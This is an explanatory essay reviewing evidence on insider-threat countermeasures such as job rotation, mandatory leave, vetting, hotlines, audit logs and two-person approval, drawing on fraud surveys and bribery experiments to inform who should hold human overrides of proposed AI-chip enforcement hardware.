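# Which insider-threat countermeasures work: the evidence, and its use in designing human overrides of AI enforcement hardware

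## Six measures against insiders, and how to tell whether they work

An insider threat is the danger that someone an organisation trusts will use that trust to harm it. A bank clerk can move money out of dormant accounts, an engineer can copy designs for a competitor, and a technician at a nuclear site can switch off an alarm. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including repair staff. Nearly all of these people are honest, so for judging countermeasures it is more useful to define an insider as a person with legitimate access who misuses it.

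Insiders are harder to stop than burglars. Guidance for nuclear sites from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2020) attributes this to their access, their authority over others and their knowledge of the defences. An insider can choose the weakest target and the best moment, and can steal over months in amounts too small for the instruments to detect.

People who design controls for artificial intelligence now face the same problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor what goes in and out and could refuse computations that break a set of rules, such as a training run above an agreed size. Such components are enforcement hardware, and an override is a human decision to stop them, permit what they would refuse, or change their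 rules. The paper leaves open who would control the rules, and mentions possible holders ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states (a set number that must agree). Whoever holds the override will act through staff, and a few of those staff might seize it for their own ends or block it when everyone else needs it. The idea is too new to have a record of misconduct to learn from, so most of the usable evidence comes from places that do have one, such as banks, nuclear sites and government offices.

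### Four routes to betrayal

People misuse their access because of greed, conviction, coercion or deception. The IAEA lists the motives as money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion, and treats separately the "unwitting insider", someone an adversary exploits without their knowing it. Revenge and ego are closest to conviction, because the reward is not money and a search for unexplained wealth will miss it.

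The route matters because a countermeasure that works against one may do nothing against another. A greedy employee wants to enjoy the proceeds and so has good reason to fear discovery. Someone who acts from conviction may accept being caught. A blackmail victim weighs the employer's penalty against the blackmailer's threat, which may well be worse. Deceived employees don't fear punishment because they believe they are doing their jobs, so only a check by someone who hasn't been deceived can help. CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026 and, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, added guidance on artificial intelligence, which attackers can use to manipulate staff.

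Rex Booth, security chief at the software company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when an action comes through legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account.

### The six measures

Job rotation moves staff between posts on a schedule. The successor takes over the files and balances, so an embezzler must either fix the books before the move or let the successor see that they don't add up. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for US bank examiners, *Internal Routine and Controls* (2004), calls for rotation that the bank plans but does not announce to staff, presumably because a warning would give people time to hide problems.

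Mandatory leave is a required continuous absence during which someone else does the job. Many embezzlements stay hidden only if the thief is there every day to alter records and field awkward questions from customers. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025) calls for at least two consecutive weeks, long enough for pending transactions to clear. It also calls for the bank to cut the absent person's remote access and to forbid colleagues from carrying out that person's instructions. Most important, another employee must process the daily work, because nobody else will examine it if it piles up until the absent person returns.

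Continuous vetting monitors the person rather than their work. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2021), from the audit office of the US Congress, uses the older name "continuous evaluation" for systems that run frequent automated record checks on people in national security posts. These checks can reveal an arrest or mounting debt before any betrayal. The IAEA advises assessors to look for financial trouble, addiction, grievances and anything else an outsider could use to apply pressure. Greed and vulnerability to coercion are more likely to leave such signs than ideological conviction, which does not appear in credit records.

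A reporting channel is a hotline, web form or office through which staff can report misconduct, with or without giving their names. It makes it easier for colleagues to report what they have already noticed, but detects nothing by itself. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all the reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that detection depended on employees, journalists and industry regulators, and not chiefly on investors, auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Access to information and the prospect of a financial reward each made people more likely to blow the whistle.

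An audit log is a record of who did what and when. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards institute's catalogue of safeguards, lists recording events, reviewing the records and protecting them as separate controls. They need to be separate because recording events doesn't help detect misuse unless someone reads the log, and the log can't be used as proof if the people it records can edit it. The catalogue's rule on separation of duties, as given in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, therefore bars the people who administer access from also administering the audit.

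Multi-party approval requires the consent of two or more people before an action takes effect. It is also called dual control, the two-person rule or the four-eyes principle, though *Internal Routine and Controls* distinguishes joint custody, where two people hold separate keys to one vault, from dual control, where one person verifies another's work. If both keyholders guard their keys, opening the vault improperly requires collusion, meaning cooperation between people who are supposed to check one another. The rule can also fail without collusion. The IAEA warns that long friendship makes partners complacent, and it insists that each be able to recognise a wrong action on sight, because a second approver who cannot do so provides no check. NIST's guidance, in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations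 to weigh the danger of waiting for a second person when safety demands an immediate response, a serious concern for any emergency override.

### Detection and deterrence

Each of these measures can work through detection or deterrence. Detection means finding misconduct that has happened or is under way, and one can measure it by the share of misconduct found and the time taken to find it. Deterrence means preventing misconduct by making people expect to be discovered or to fail. A hidden monitor that nobody knows about might catch many thieves without deterring any, while a dummy camera might deter thieves for years even though it can't detect theft.

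Detection and deterrence are still connected. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from NIJ, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, treats deterrence as a choice in which people weigh the benefits of crime against its consequences, and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far more than punishment does. It draws on the criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose *Deterrence* also emphasizes the certainty of apprehension over the severity of punishment. If this carries over to offices, a measure that staff know to be good at detection should also deter, and harsher penalties alone should achieve little. But the research is about crime in general, and its model of people weighing consequences fits the greedy insider much better than the believer, and doesn't fit the deceived at all.

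Deterrence leaves no cases to count, because nobody makes a record when a clerk remembers the compulsory two weeks' leave in August and decides not to steal. The IAEA concedes that the effect of preventive measures is difficult to measure, whereas operators can often quantify the likelihood of detection.

Worse, the number of discovered cases mixes the two effects, because it equals the misconduct committed multiplied by the share discovered. Suppose a firm suffers 90 thefts a year and discovers a third of them, or 30. After it starts enforcing leave, thefts fall to 60 and it discovers half of them, which is again 30. The number of discovered cases is unchanged, even though the measure prevented 30 thefts a year and improved detection.

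### The missing denominator

To separate the effects, an investigator needs to know the total amount of misconduct, including any that went undetected. This total is the denominator of the detection rate, and organisations almost never know it.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much wrongdoing of a different kind, companies misleading their shareholders, comes to light. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies in 2001, when the scandal at its client Enron destroyed it. Its former clients then came under scrutiny from new auditors, suspicious journalists and short-sellers. If this scrutiny had exposed every fraud, the share that normally comes to light would equal the rate at which fraud surfaced in other companies divided by the rate among former Andersen clients. The scrutiny surely missed some,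 so this ratio is an upper limit. The best estimate of the ratio is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, and separate definitions of misconduct gave figures between 0.29 and 0.52. So in normal times, about two-thirds or more of such frauds stay hidden.

The design also excludes the effect of deterrence, because Dyck and colleagues counted only misconduct that began before the scrutiny, which nobody had foreseen. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients, which earlier accounting research supports. It also concerns allegations that companies settled out of court, and misreporting by companies is only an analogy for theft or sabotage by employees, which could be detected more or less often. Still, most of the fraud escaped notice even though these were large public companies with professional auditors.

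Collections of insider cases have the same gap. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, base their advice on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. The collection therefore omits cases that nobody noticed, that ended in a quiet dismissal, or that failed in court. Because inclusion depends on getting caught, the collection has a selection bias against careful insiders. Finance and insurance account for 28% of the victim organisations, which might mean that banks suffer more betrayal or only that they look harder for it. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that dependable data are scarce and regard collecting incidents as one of the most reliable methods available. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), from a US national laboratory,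 identifies the same scarcity as an obstacle to detecting insiders at nuclear facilities.

A related fault is the lack of a comparison group. DISA's *Insider Threat* (2024), a training course from the US Defense Department's information systems agency, says that 80% of known American spies had shown behaviour of security concern. The figure means little without the share of loyal employees who behave the same way. If that share were 5%, and ten people in a workforce of 100,000 were spies, a search for the behaviour would pick out eight spies and about 5,000 innocent colleagues. The course also says that 70% of known spies volunteered. Like the 80% figure, this covers only known spies, and those whom a foreign service recruited with care may be the ones nobody has found.

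Organisations that adopt a control also differ from those that do not, so a raw comparison can overstate or understate the control's effect, and usually nobody can tell which. The Federal Reserve lets smaller banks rotate staff continuously instead of requiring them to take leave, so a comparison of banks with and without required leave is partly a comparison of large banks with small ones. Some firms tighten their rules after a scandal, which makes the rules look useless or even harmful. Others adopt every control on the list because they are well run, so each control appears to have the effect of all of them. The IAEA recommends matching protection at nuclear sites to the sensitivity of the target, so the strictest measures surround the targets an insider would most want to reach.

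### What each kind of study can settle

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems. Researchers give volunteers a task in which they can earn more by cheating, randomly assign some of them to work under a control, and compare the groups. Because assignment is random, the control is the only systematic difference between the groups. A well-designed task also lets the experimenter measure all the cheating, caught or not. The experimenter can then calculate what share was caught, and measure deterrence by comparing how much each group cheated. The weakness of these experiments is that they are unrealistic, since volunteers play for small sums over an hour or so and have not been friends for ten years with the person they are supposed to check.

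In a field trial, an employer introduces a measure for some staff or branches and not others, ideally chosen at random. The obstacle is that serious offences are rare. If one employee in a thousand commits a serious fraud each year, a year-long trial with 2,000 people in each group would see about two cases per group if the measure had no effect, and a measure that halved the rate would prevent only one. Trials therefore tend to count frequent, minor offences, and a result about petty theft may not apply to sabotage by someone committed to a cause.

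Natural experiments, such as the Andersen collapse, use an outside event that changes scrutiny or rules for some organisations for reasons unrelated to their conduct. They capture serious misconduct by real people. Their conclusions depend on the groups having been alike beforehand, which researchers can support but never fully prove.

Auditors check whether a measure exists, whether it runs as designed and whether anyone reviews its results. GAO reported that about three-quarters of the eligible national security workforce in executive-branch agencies was under continuous evaluation by March 2021, but that the office in charge had not assessed how well the programme performed. Such a finding leaves a claim of effectiveness unsupported, but it does not show that the vetting fails. Nuclear operators can go further by staging insider attempts and recording how many their staff notice, although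 these tests cover only the kinds of attempt that the planners thought of.

Case records, such as court files and official inquiries, show step by step how an insider got past a control. One well-documented case proves that two approvers can collude, but even many cases can't establish how often this happens, because the records leave out the attempts that a control discouraged and the betrayals that nobody discovered.

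In surveys, investigators or companies report how the frauds they found came to light, how long each lasted, and which controls the victim had. Surveys cover far more cases and more kinds of measure than any experiment, and they are the usual source of the figures consultants quote. But they include only frauds that were discovered, and the victims chose their own controls. If frauds end sooner at firms that rotate staff, rotation may be the reason, or those firms may be better run overall.

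## What surveys of discovered fraud show

The best-known survey of this kind comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for people who investigate fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss to the employer was $104,000, and the median time before discovery was 12 months.

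The cases came from an online questionnaire, open to certified examiners from July to September 2025. Each examiner described the largest fraud they had investigated in the period, then answered questions about the culprit, the victim and the controls in place. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Of 10,276 responses, ACFE could use 2,402. For the previous edition, *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), ACFE invited 53,118 examiners and got 1,921 usable cases, so fewer than one in 25 of those invited supplied a usable case.

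These rules under-represent small thefts, because 29% of the examiners in the 2026 survey had investigated more than 20 frauds in two years and could report only the largest. They also exclude unsolved cases. The survey defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment, so it is mostly about greed and is no guide to saboteurs with a cause or to employees deceived by an outsider. It covers only some of the six measures. The questionnaire lists 18 controls, including hotlines and, as a single item, job rotation and mandatory vacation, but not multi-party approval. A separate question covers background checks before hiring.

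### How the frauds came to light

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit (15%), and have been the most common means of discovery in every edition of the survey since 1996. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Only 14% of tips were anonymous, or about 6% of all cases. Anonymity may matter more than this share suggests, because a frightened witness with no anonymous channel may keep quiet, and a fraud that nobody reports may never enter the survey. A hotline's own records would be better evidence of how much anonymity matters.

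Frauds found through tips had lasted a median of 12 months, longer than those found by surveillance (six months) or automated transaction monitoring (seven), but shorter than those found through police notification (24). ACFE concludes that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. That comparison is partly circular, because the employer's own checks have usually already failed by the time the police notify it, which leaves the longest-running frauds for the police to report.

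The survey's claim about training is weaker still. ACFE reports that employees who had received fraud awareness training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71% of employee whistleblowers had received it and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations gave their employees such training. If training had no effect, and organisations with and without training had similar numbers of staff, about 67% of the whistleblowers would have had it anyway, which is only four percentage points below the reported figure.

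### Controls and the size of losses

To judge the controls, ACFE compares the median loss at victims that had each one with the median at victims that lacked it, and does the same for duration. All 18 controls go with smaller losses. These are the results for the ones that matter most here, with a code of conduct added for comparison:

| Control | Share of cases with it | Median loss, with / without | Median duration, with / without |
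|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 / $108,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 months |

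At face value, job rotation or leave halves the loss from a fraud, a hotline cuts it by a third, and paying whistleblowers barely reduces it. A single survey question covers both rotation and leave, so nobody can tell which one reduces the loss. A bank that knows who rotated and who took leave is better placed to separate their effects.

The result for codes of conduct is a reason to doubt the whole column. A code is only a document, yet it is associated with the same 50% reduction as surprise audits, in which someone examines the books unannounced. ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* (2020) suggests that codes help by making staff expect detection, and perhaps they do a little. The more likely explanation seems to be that the 12% of victims without even a code were lax in many other ways too.

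The percentages are implausible as separate causal effects. If they were separate, and if they multiplied, an organisation that adopted all 18 controls would shrink a $200,000 fraud to about $35. Organisations tend to adopt the controls together, so the percentages overlap.

The most obvious explanation for the bundles is organisation size. Rotation or leave was in place at 32% of victims with 100 or more employees but only 8% of smaller ones, and hotlines were in place at 85% and 24% respectively. But size can't explain much of the gap in losses in 2026, because losses hardly varied with it. The median loss was $126,000 at organisations with fewer than 100 employees and between $100,000 and $123,000 at larger ones.

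Industry and the culprit's rank are more likely explanations. The median fraud at a bank or other financial firm lasted eight months, the same as for victims with rotation or leave. US bank supervisors call for both practices, so banks in that group may partly explain its shorter frauds. Rank matters even more, with a median loss of $50,000 and a duration of eight months for frauds by ordinary employees, compared with $475,000 and 23 months for those by owners and executives. Owners seldom rotate jobs, and organisations that rotate staff may have fewer owners and executives among their culprits, as the financial firms in the survey do. If so, their typical fraud will be smaller and shorter whether or not rotation works.

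### Two ways to be misled

A useless control can appear to halve losses. Suppose careful firms, whose managers read the accounts every month, typically lose $60,000 before catching a fraud, while careless firms lose $120,000. Examiners report 100 frauds from each kind of firm. Some of these firms have a control that does nothing, such as an honesty pledge that staff sign without reading. Careful firms are more likely to adopt the pledge, so 80 of the 100 careful victims have it, compared with 20 of the 100 careless ones.

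Of the victims with the pledge, 80 firms then lost $60,000 and 20 lost $120,000, so their median loss is $60,000. Among the victims without it, the proportions are reversed and the median is $120,000. The pledge therefore appears to cut losses by 50%, about the same as rotation in the real survey. Using medians exaggerates the difference here, since the average losses are $72,000 and $108,000, a reduction of only a third.

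A comparison of median losses can also misstate what an effective control does. Suppose a group of firms discovers three frauds, of $100,000, $150,000 and $200,000, so the median is $150,000. A hotline then reveals two more that would have stayed hidden, of $20,000 and $60,000, and the median falls to $100,000. These two medians match the survey's figures for victims without and with hotlines. In this example, the hotline improved detection without reducing the amount stolen, yet the lower median makes it look as if losses fell.

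Statisticians can address some of these problems by comparing firms that are otherwise alike. *Cutting fraud losses in Canadian organizations* (Peltier-Rivest and Lanoue, 2015) puts hotlines, ethics training, surprise audits, internal and external audits and background checks into a single regression. This helps separate the effects of controls that firms use together, but it can't account for frauds that nobody discovered or that the controls prevented.

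Surveys of discovered fraud can miss a strong deterrent because they don't count the frauds it prevented. Suppose 1,000 firms enforce mandatory leave and 1,000 otherwise identical firms don't. At the firms without the rule, staff commit 100 frauds a year and the firms discover 50, with a median loss of $100,000. The rule deters four out of five would-be thieves, whether they would have stolen large or small sums, so the firms that enforce it suffer 20 frauds and discover 10, also with a median loss of $100,000. A survey of fraud examiners would collect these 60 cases and show no reduction in median loss, even though the rule prevented 80 of 100 frauds. If the rule mainly deterred people who would have stolen small sums, the median loss among the remaining cases would rise, and the rule would look harmful.

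The deterrent's one visible effect is that the imaginary firms that enforce leave, half of the total, account for only a sixth of the cases. In the real survey, 27% of victims had rotation or leave. That would suggest strong protection if half of all comparable organisations had it, and the opposite if only a tenth did. We can't tell which from the survey, because it samples frauds, not organisations. ACFE's 2018 *Report to the Nations* states that it is "nearly impossible to measure the amount of fraud prevented" by a particular control.

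Undetected frauds can bias the comparison in either direction. If employee theft stays hidden as often as the corporate fraud that Dyck and colleagues studied, and rotation exposes old, expensive schemes that would otherwise never surface, those cases raise the median for organisations that rotate. Rotation would then look less effective because it had uncovered fraud that other organisations missed.

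### How stable are the rankings?

If the percentages measured real effects, they should not change much from one edition to the next. For rotation and leave they change a great deal. The table adds the 2018, 2020 and 2024 editions and ACFE's *Report to the Nations 2022* (2022):

| Edition | Rotation or leave: reduction in median loss (rank among 18) | Rotation or leave: duration, with / without | Hotline: reduction in loss | Surprise audits: reduction in loss |
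|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 23% (16th) | 10 / 18 months | 50% | 51% |
| 2020 | 23% (17th) | 9 / 18 months | 49% | 33% |
| 2022 | 54% (1st) | 8 / 16 months | 50% | 50% |
| 2024 | 23% (18th) | 8 / 16 months | 50% | 63% |
| 2026 | 49% (5th) | 8 / 12 months | 33% | 50% |

Job rotation and mandatory leave looked like the best of the 18 controls in 2022, the worst in 2024 and one of the best again in 2026. Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the reduction associated with hotlines fell from 50% to 33%. Management review, surprise audits and data monitoring were associated with reductions of at least 50% in both editions, but in 2020 the figure for surprise audits and data monitoring was only 33%.

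Chance could produce swings of this size. In 2026 a quarter of the losses were below $22,000 and a quarter were above $600,000. Given that spread, and at most about 650 cases in the group with rotation or leave, a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for the 49% reduction at about 30% to 60%. For the 2024 figure of 23%, the interval runs from a 45% reduction to a slight increase. The two intervals overlap, and they account only for random error, not for the biases above. Rounding adds to the swings. In 2026, nine of the 18 medians for victims with a control were exactly $100,000, presumably because examiners tend to give round numbers.

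The difference in duration is steadier. In all five editions, frauds lasted a median of eight to ten months at organisations with rotation or leave, and 12 to 18 months elsewhere. Such a consistent gap is hard to attribute to chance, though banks or generally better management could still explain it. It is the survey's most consistent evidence in favour of rotation and leave, but it concerns detection and does not measure deterrence.

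### Background checks

In the 2026 survey, 64% of the victim organisations ran a background check on the culprit before hiring them. Of those checks, 88% found nothing. The other 12% raised at least one red flag, and the organisation hired the person anyway. That share was 10% in 2018 and 21% in 2022.

Of the culprits, 88% had never been charged with fraud and 85% had no known history of being punished or dismissed for it, so looking only at someone's past would miss most of them. The 88% is not a failure rate for background checks, because it leaves out applicants whom a check kept from being hired. Employers are partly to blame for the clean records. They referred 69% of cases to law enforcement in 2008 but only 54% in the 2026 survey. ACFE's research director, Mason Wilder, points out in Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud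 Prevention* (2026) that a thief whose employer stays quiet can repeat the scheme at the next job.

Continuous vetting is supposed to fill this gap by detecting trouble that starts after hiring. Examiners often reported such trouble, saying that 39% of culprits were living beyond their means and 29% had financial difficulties. But they made these judgements after they knew who was guilty, and, as with the Defense Department's figures on spies, there is no comparison group of honest colleagues. The same caution applies to a finding relevant to mandatory leave, that culprits who refused to take vacations caused a median loss of $250,000, more than twice the overall median. This fits the idea that some frauds require the thief to be at work every day. But the larger loss could also arise because a fraud that goes on for years both costs more and gives colleagues longer to notice that someone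 never takes time off.

### Overridden controls and accomplices

Examiners blamed 33% of the frauds mainly on a lack of controls and 19% on an override of existing ones. "Override" here means that the culprit got round a control, not that someone made an authorised decision to stop or change a machine. The 19% is the examiners' opinion, and it depends on what controls there were to override. In the 2020 edition, ACFE reported override as the main weakness in 20% of cases at organisations with 100 or more employees and 12% at smaller ones, which more often had no adequate control to override. An organisation that adds controls should therefore expect overrides to account for a larger share of its remaining frauds.

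One way to get past a control is to recruit the person who operates it. About half of the frauds in 2026 (49%) had more than one perpetrator, and losses rose steeply with the number:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Part of this is that more people are taking a share. At the median, two perpetrators took $62,500 each, hardly more than one person alone. Groups of three or more took at most $108,000 each, so larger groups do seem to steal more per person. Their frauds lasted no longer, but in the same 12 months they took nearly six times as much in total as a lone perpetrator. Perhaps accomplices can hide bigger thefts, or bigger thefts need more people. The pattern looks solid, because it also appeared in 2024, when the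 medians were $75,000 for one perpetrator and $329,000 for three or more.

These figures don't show that a two-person rule fails half the time. Many of the accomplices were outsiders who were never supposed to check anyone. Vendors made up 29% and customers 11%, compared with 48% who were fellow employees. Corruption featured in 45% of all the cases, and that category includes bribery, which always needs a second party. The questionnaire also inflates the share of frauds with accomplices, because it asks each examiner for their largest case and frauds with accomplices are larger.

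Even so, anyone who designs an approval rule should assume that a dishonest insider can find a partner, and that this may get easier with time. In the 2022 edition, ACFE found that 64% of the frauds by people with more than ten years' service had multiple perpetrators, compared with 56% of those by people with five years or less. The gap is small and may partly reflect seniority, which usually comes with long service, but it is consistent with the advice to rotate approvers.

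## Laboratory experiments on rotation, shared approval and bribery

Laboratory experiments can record how often a second approver turns down a dishonest colleague, which surveys of discovered fraud can't measure because a refusal leaves no fraud to report. Many use a version of the bribery game, in which one volunteer plays a firm that wants an improper favour and another plays the official who can grant it.

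### How the bribery game works

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) used a three-step game. Each player started a round with 12 units of play money, worth five euro cents apiece.

The briber first sends the official between 0 and 12 units. The experimenter triples the amount, on the assumption that money means more to a modestly paid official than to a rich firm. The official then accepts or rejects the bribe. An official who rejects it keeps the original amount as a reward for honesty, and the rest of the tripled sum goes to the public. An official who accepts keeps the whole tripled sum and then decides whether to deliver the favour, which is worth 16 units to the briber and costs the official 4 and the public 24. An official who takes the bribe without delivering the favour saves the 4 units and costs the public only 4. In some sessions the "public" was four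 other participants chosen at random, and in others it was a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

Suppose the briber sends 5 units. The official receives 15, spends 4 on delivering the favour and ends the round with 23. The briber, having paid 5 and gained 16, also ends with 23. Each is 11 units better off than if the briber had offered nothing. But the official could keep the 15 units and do nothing, ending with 27 and leaving the briber with 7. The deal therefore depends on trust, because no court will enforce a bribe and a briber who expects the official to cheat will offer nothing.

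Repeated dealings make trust easier. If the same two people meet for ten rounds, an official who cheats gains 4 units now but may lose 11 in every remaining round. In Schikora's experiment, bribers and lone officials completed a corrupt deal in a quarter of the possible cases, and bribers most often sent 5 units, which splits the gains equally. Strictly selfish and far-sighted players would never have started. In the last round, the official would have no future bribes to protect and would cheat, so the briber would offer nothing. The official would then have nothing to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

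A countermeasure can therefore work without catching anyone, if it makes the two sides trust each other less.

### Rotation

In 1998 the German government directed its offices to rotate staff in posts prone to corruption. Abbink tested the idea at the University of Bonn in *Staff Rotation* (1999), later published as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). A player acting as a firm could offer a player acting as an official a bribe of up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. A corrupt decision gained the firm 20 talers, cost the official 6 and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop. Some firms faced the same official for 30 rounds. The computer randomly re-paired the others after every round to imitate rotation, and nobody knew whom they were facing.

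Rotation cut the average offer by 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of rounds with a corrupt decision by two-thirds, from 43% to 14%. Officials rejected bribes about as often as without rotation, so the change came mostly from firms, which offered nothing in two-thirds of the rounds. Officials who took a bribe also seemed less likely to deliver the favour, but when Abbink compared bribes of similar size, the difference could have been due to chance.

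These effects are large, but there are reasons to expect smaller ones in an office. The fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment that used the same software, so Abbink did not assign people to the two conditions at random. The rotation was also more extreme than in a real office, where an official stays in a post for years and a firm can find out who the successor is or ask the old official for an introduction. Abbink accepts that the design shows the direction of the effect but not its size in practice, and that it leaves out the cost of retraining people.

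Officials in Abbink's game had no files for a successor to inherit, so the game does not test whether a successor would discover wrongdoing, which is the benefit of rotation that matters most to a bank. It tests only the effect of separating officials from partners they know, which could hinder an insider who sells favours to outsiders but not an embezzler who works alone.

Two later experiments also found that rotation reduces corruption, but their results differ on whether firms offer fewer bribes. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour for a bribe when they faced strangers. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but Chinese firms did not significantly change their offers. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar,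 Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour, which removes the briber's main worry, that the official will take the bribe and do nothing in return. Rotation then had no effect on the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions. An organisation that judges rotation by how often outsiders try to bribe its staff might therefore see no improvement, even though staff accept fewer bribes.

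Evidence from real governments is harder to interpret. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* uses provincial records from 1998 to 2013 and finds that the proportion of rotated officials had little effect on enforcement, which followed national campaigns instead. But enforcement figures count the officials whom the authorities pursued, so they might not change if rotation made corruption both rarer and easier to discover.

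### Two officials and a veto

Schikora's main question was whether corruption falls when two officials have to agree. The experiment divided 192 participants among four arrangements and kept everyone in the same small group for ten rounds:

| Arrangement | What each official receives from a bribe of 5 | Average bribe | Corrupt deals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One briber, one official | 15 | 3.18 | 25% |
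| Two bribers, two officials who decide separately | 15 | 3.16 | 25% |
| One briber, two officials who decide jointly | 15 | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two bribers, two officials who decide jointly | 7.5 | 4.15 | 42% |

Giving each official the full 15 units is unrealistic, but each then has the same financial incentive as an official who decides alone, so any difference must come from deciding together. Splitting both the bribe and the cost of the favour is more realistic.

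When two officials decided jointly, they first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange anonymous typed messages for one minute. If they never agreed, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could veto the deal.

When two officials had to approve, they went along with bribes at rates of 47% and 42%, compared with 25% for one official acting alone, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Shared approval should have lowered the rate, because if each official goes along with probability *p* and the two decide independently, both will go along with probability *p* × *p*. With *p* at 25%, that is about 6%, though the expected rate is somewhat higher because a large bribe tempts both at once. Even if the two always thought alike, each official's power to veto should hold the rate to 25%, provided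 neither was more corruptible than an official acting alone.

Splitting the bribe seems to have helped a little, though the evidence is weak. Bribers reacted by sending more, and many sent 10 units, which fully offset the split.

The table also includes a small result on rotation. When two bribers and two officials dealt with one another separately, each briber met each official five times instead of meeting one official ten times, and corruption stayed at 25%. Splitting a briber's dealings between two officials made no difference, at least in these small groups, so rotation may need to break contact more thoroughly.

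### Why the veto failed

Nearly all of the gap in corruption between pairs and individuals came from cases where the two officials disagreed on the first vote but later approved the corrupt deal. On the first vote, both officials favoured the deal in 24% of cases when each received the full bribe, and in 22% when they split it. If that vote had been final, pairs would have been about as corrupt as individuals. The officials disagreed in another 32% of cases with full bribes and 39% with split bribes. The reluctant official could have stopped the deal in any of these cases, but it went ahead in 73% of the disagreements with full bribes and 53% of those with split bribes.

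Sharing the decision may also have changed how people voted before they had discussed the case. An official in a pair favoured the deal on the first vote about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for one who decided alone. Perhaps the pairs had learned from earlier rounds that corruption was profitable, or people felt less responsible for a decision they shared.

Some reluctant officials gave way as soon as they saw the other's vote. Others gave way after exchanging messages, which 22 of the 28 pairs did at least once. Schikora sorted the messages into 132 statements. About 56% were about earning more in later rounds, either by keeping the briber happy or by refusing a small bribe to get a bigger one. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others. In more than three-quarters of the situations where someone mentioned the harm, an argument about future profit followed, and 82% of those deals went ahead.

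Schikora concludes that the profit motive crowds out altruistic arguments, but the counts are small and allow a more hopeful reading. The 12% amounts to about 16 statements. I estimate from the percentages that about five of these were purely moral, four of them in deals that failed, and that the other 11 mixed morality with profit, nine of them in deals that succeeded. Purely moral objections may therefore have worked when people made them, but very few people did.

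Adding a second official also made corruption more expensive and, for a briber willing to pay, more reliable. Schikora estimates that a bribe of 2 units had about a 15% chance of success with an individual and 7% to 9% with a pair. For a bribe of 8 units, the chances were about 54% with an individual and 71% with a pair.

Schikora's game favoured collusion because both officials profited from every deal and neither had anything to fear from the other. A reluctant official could only refuse, whereas a real approver can also report an improper request, which makes even asking dangerous.

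### Other tests of shared approval

In a similar experiment in China and Germany, *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) also found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both as bribers and as officials. Group members could talk to each other in this experiment too.

Two experiments are more favourable to shared approval. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the check on the side paying the bribe, so that two people had to agree before a firm could pay. This made no difference when people played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) suggests that the result was better because the two people could not communicate.

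Horten tested the suggestion directly with 177 participants at the University of Passau. In every round, a firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and both had to accept for the deal to go through. Only some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

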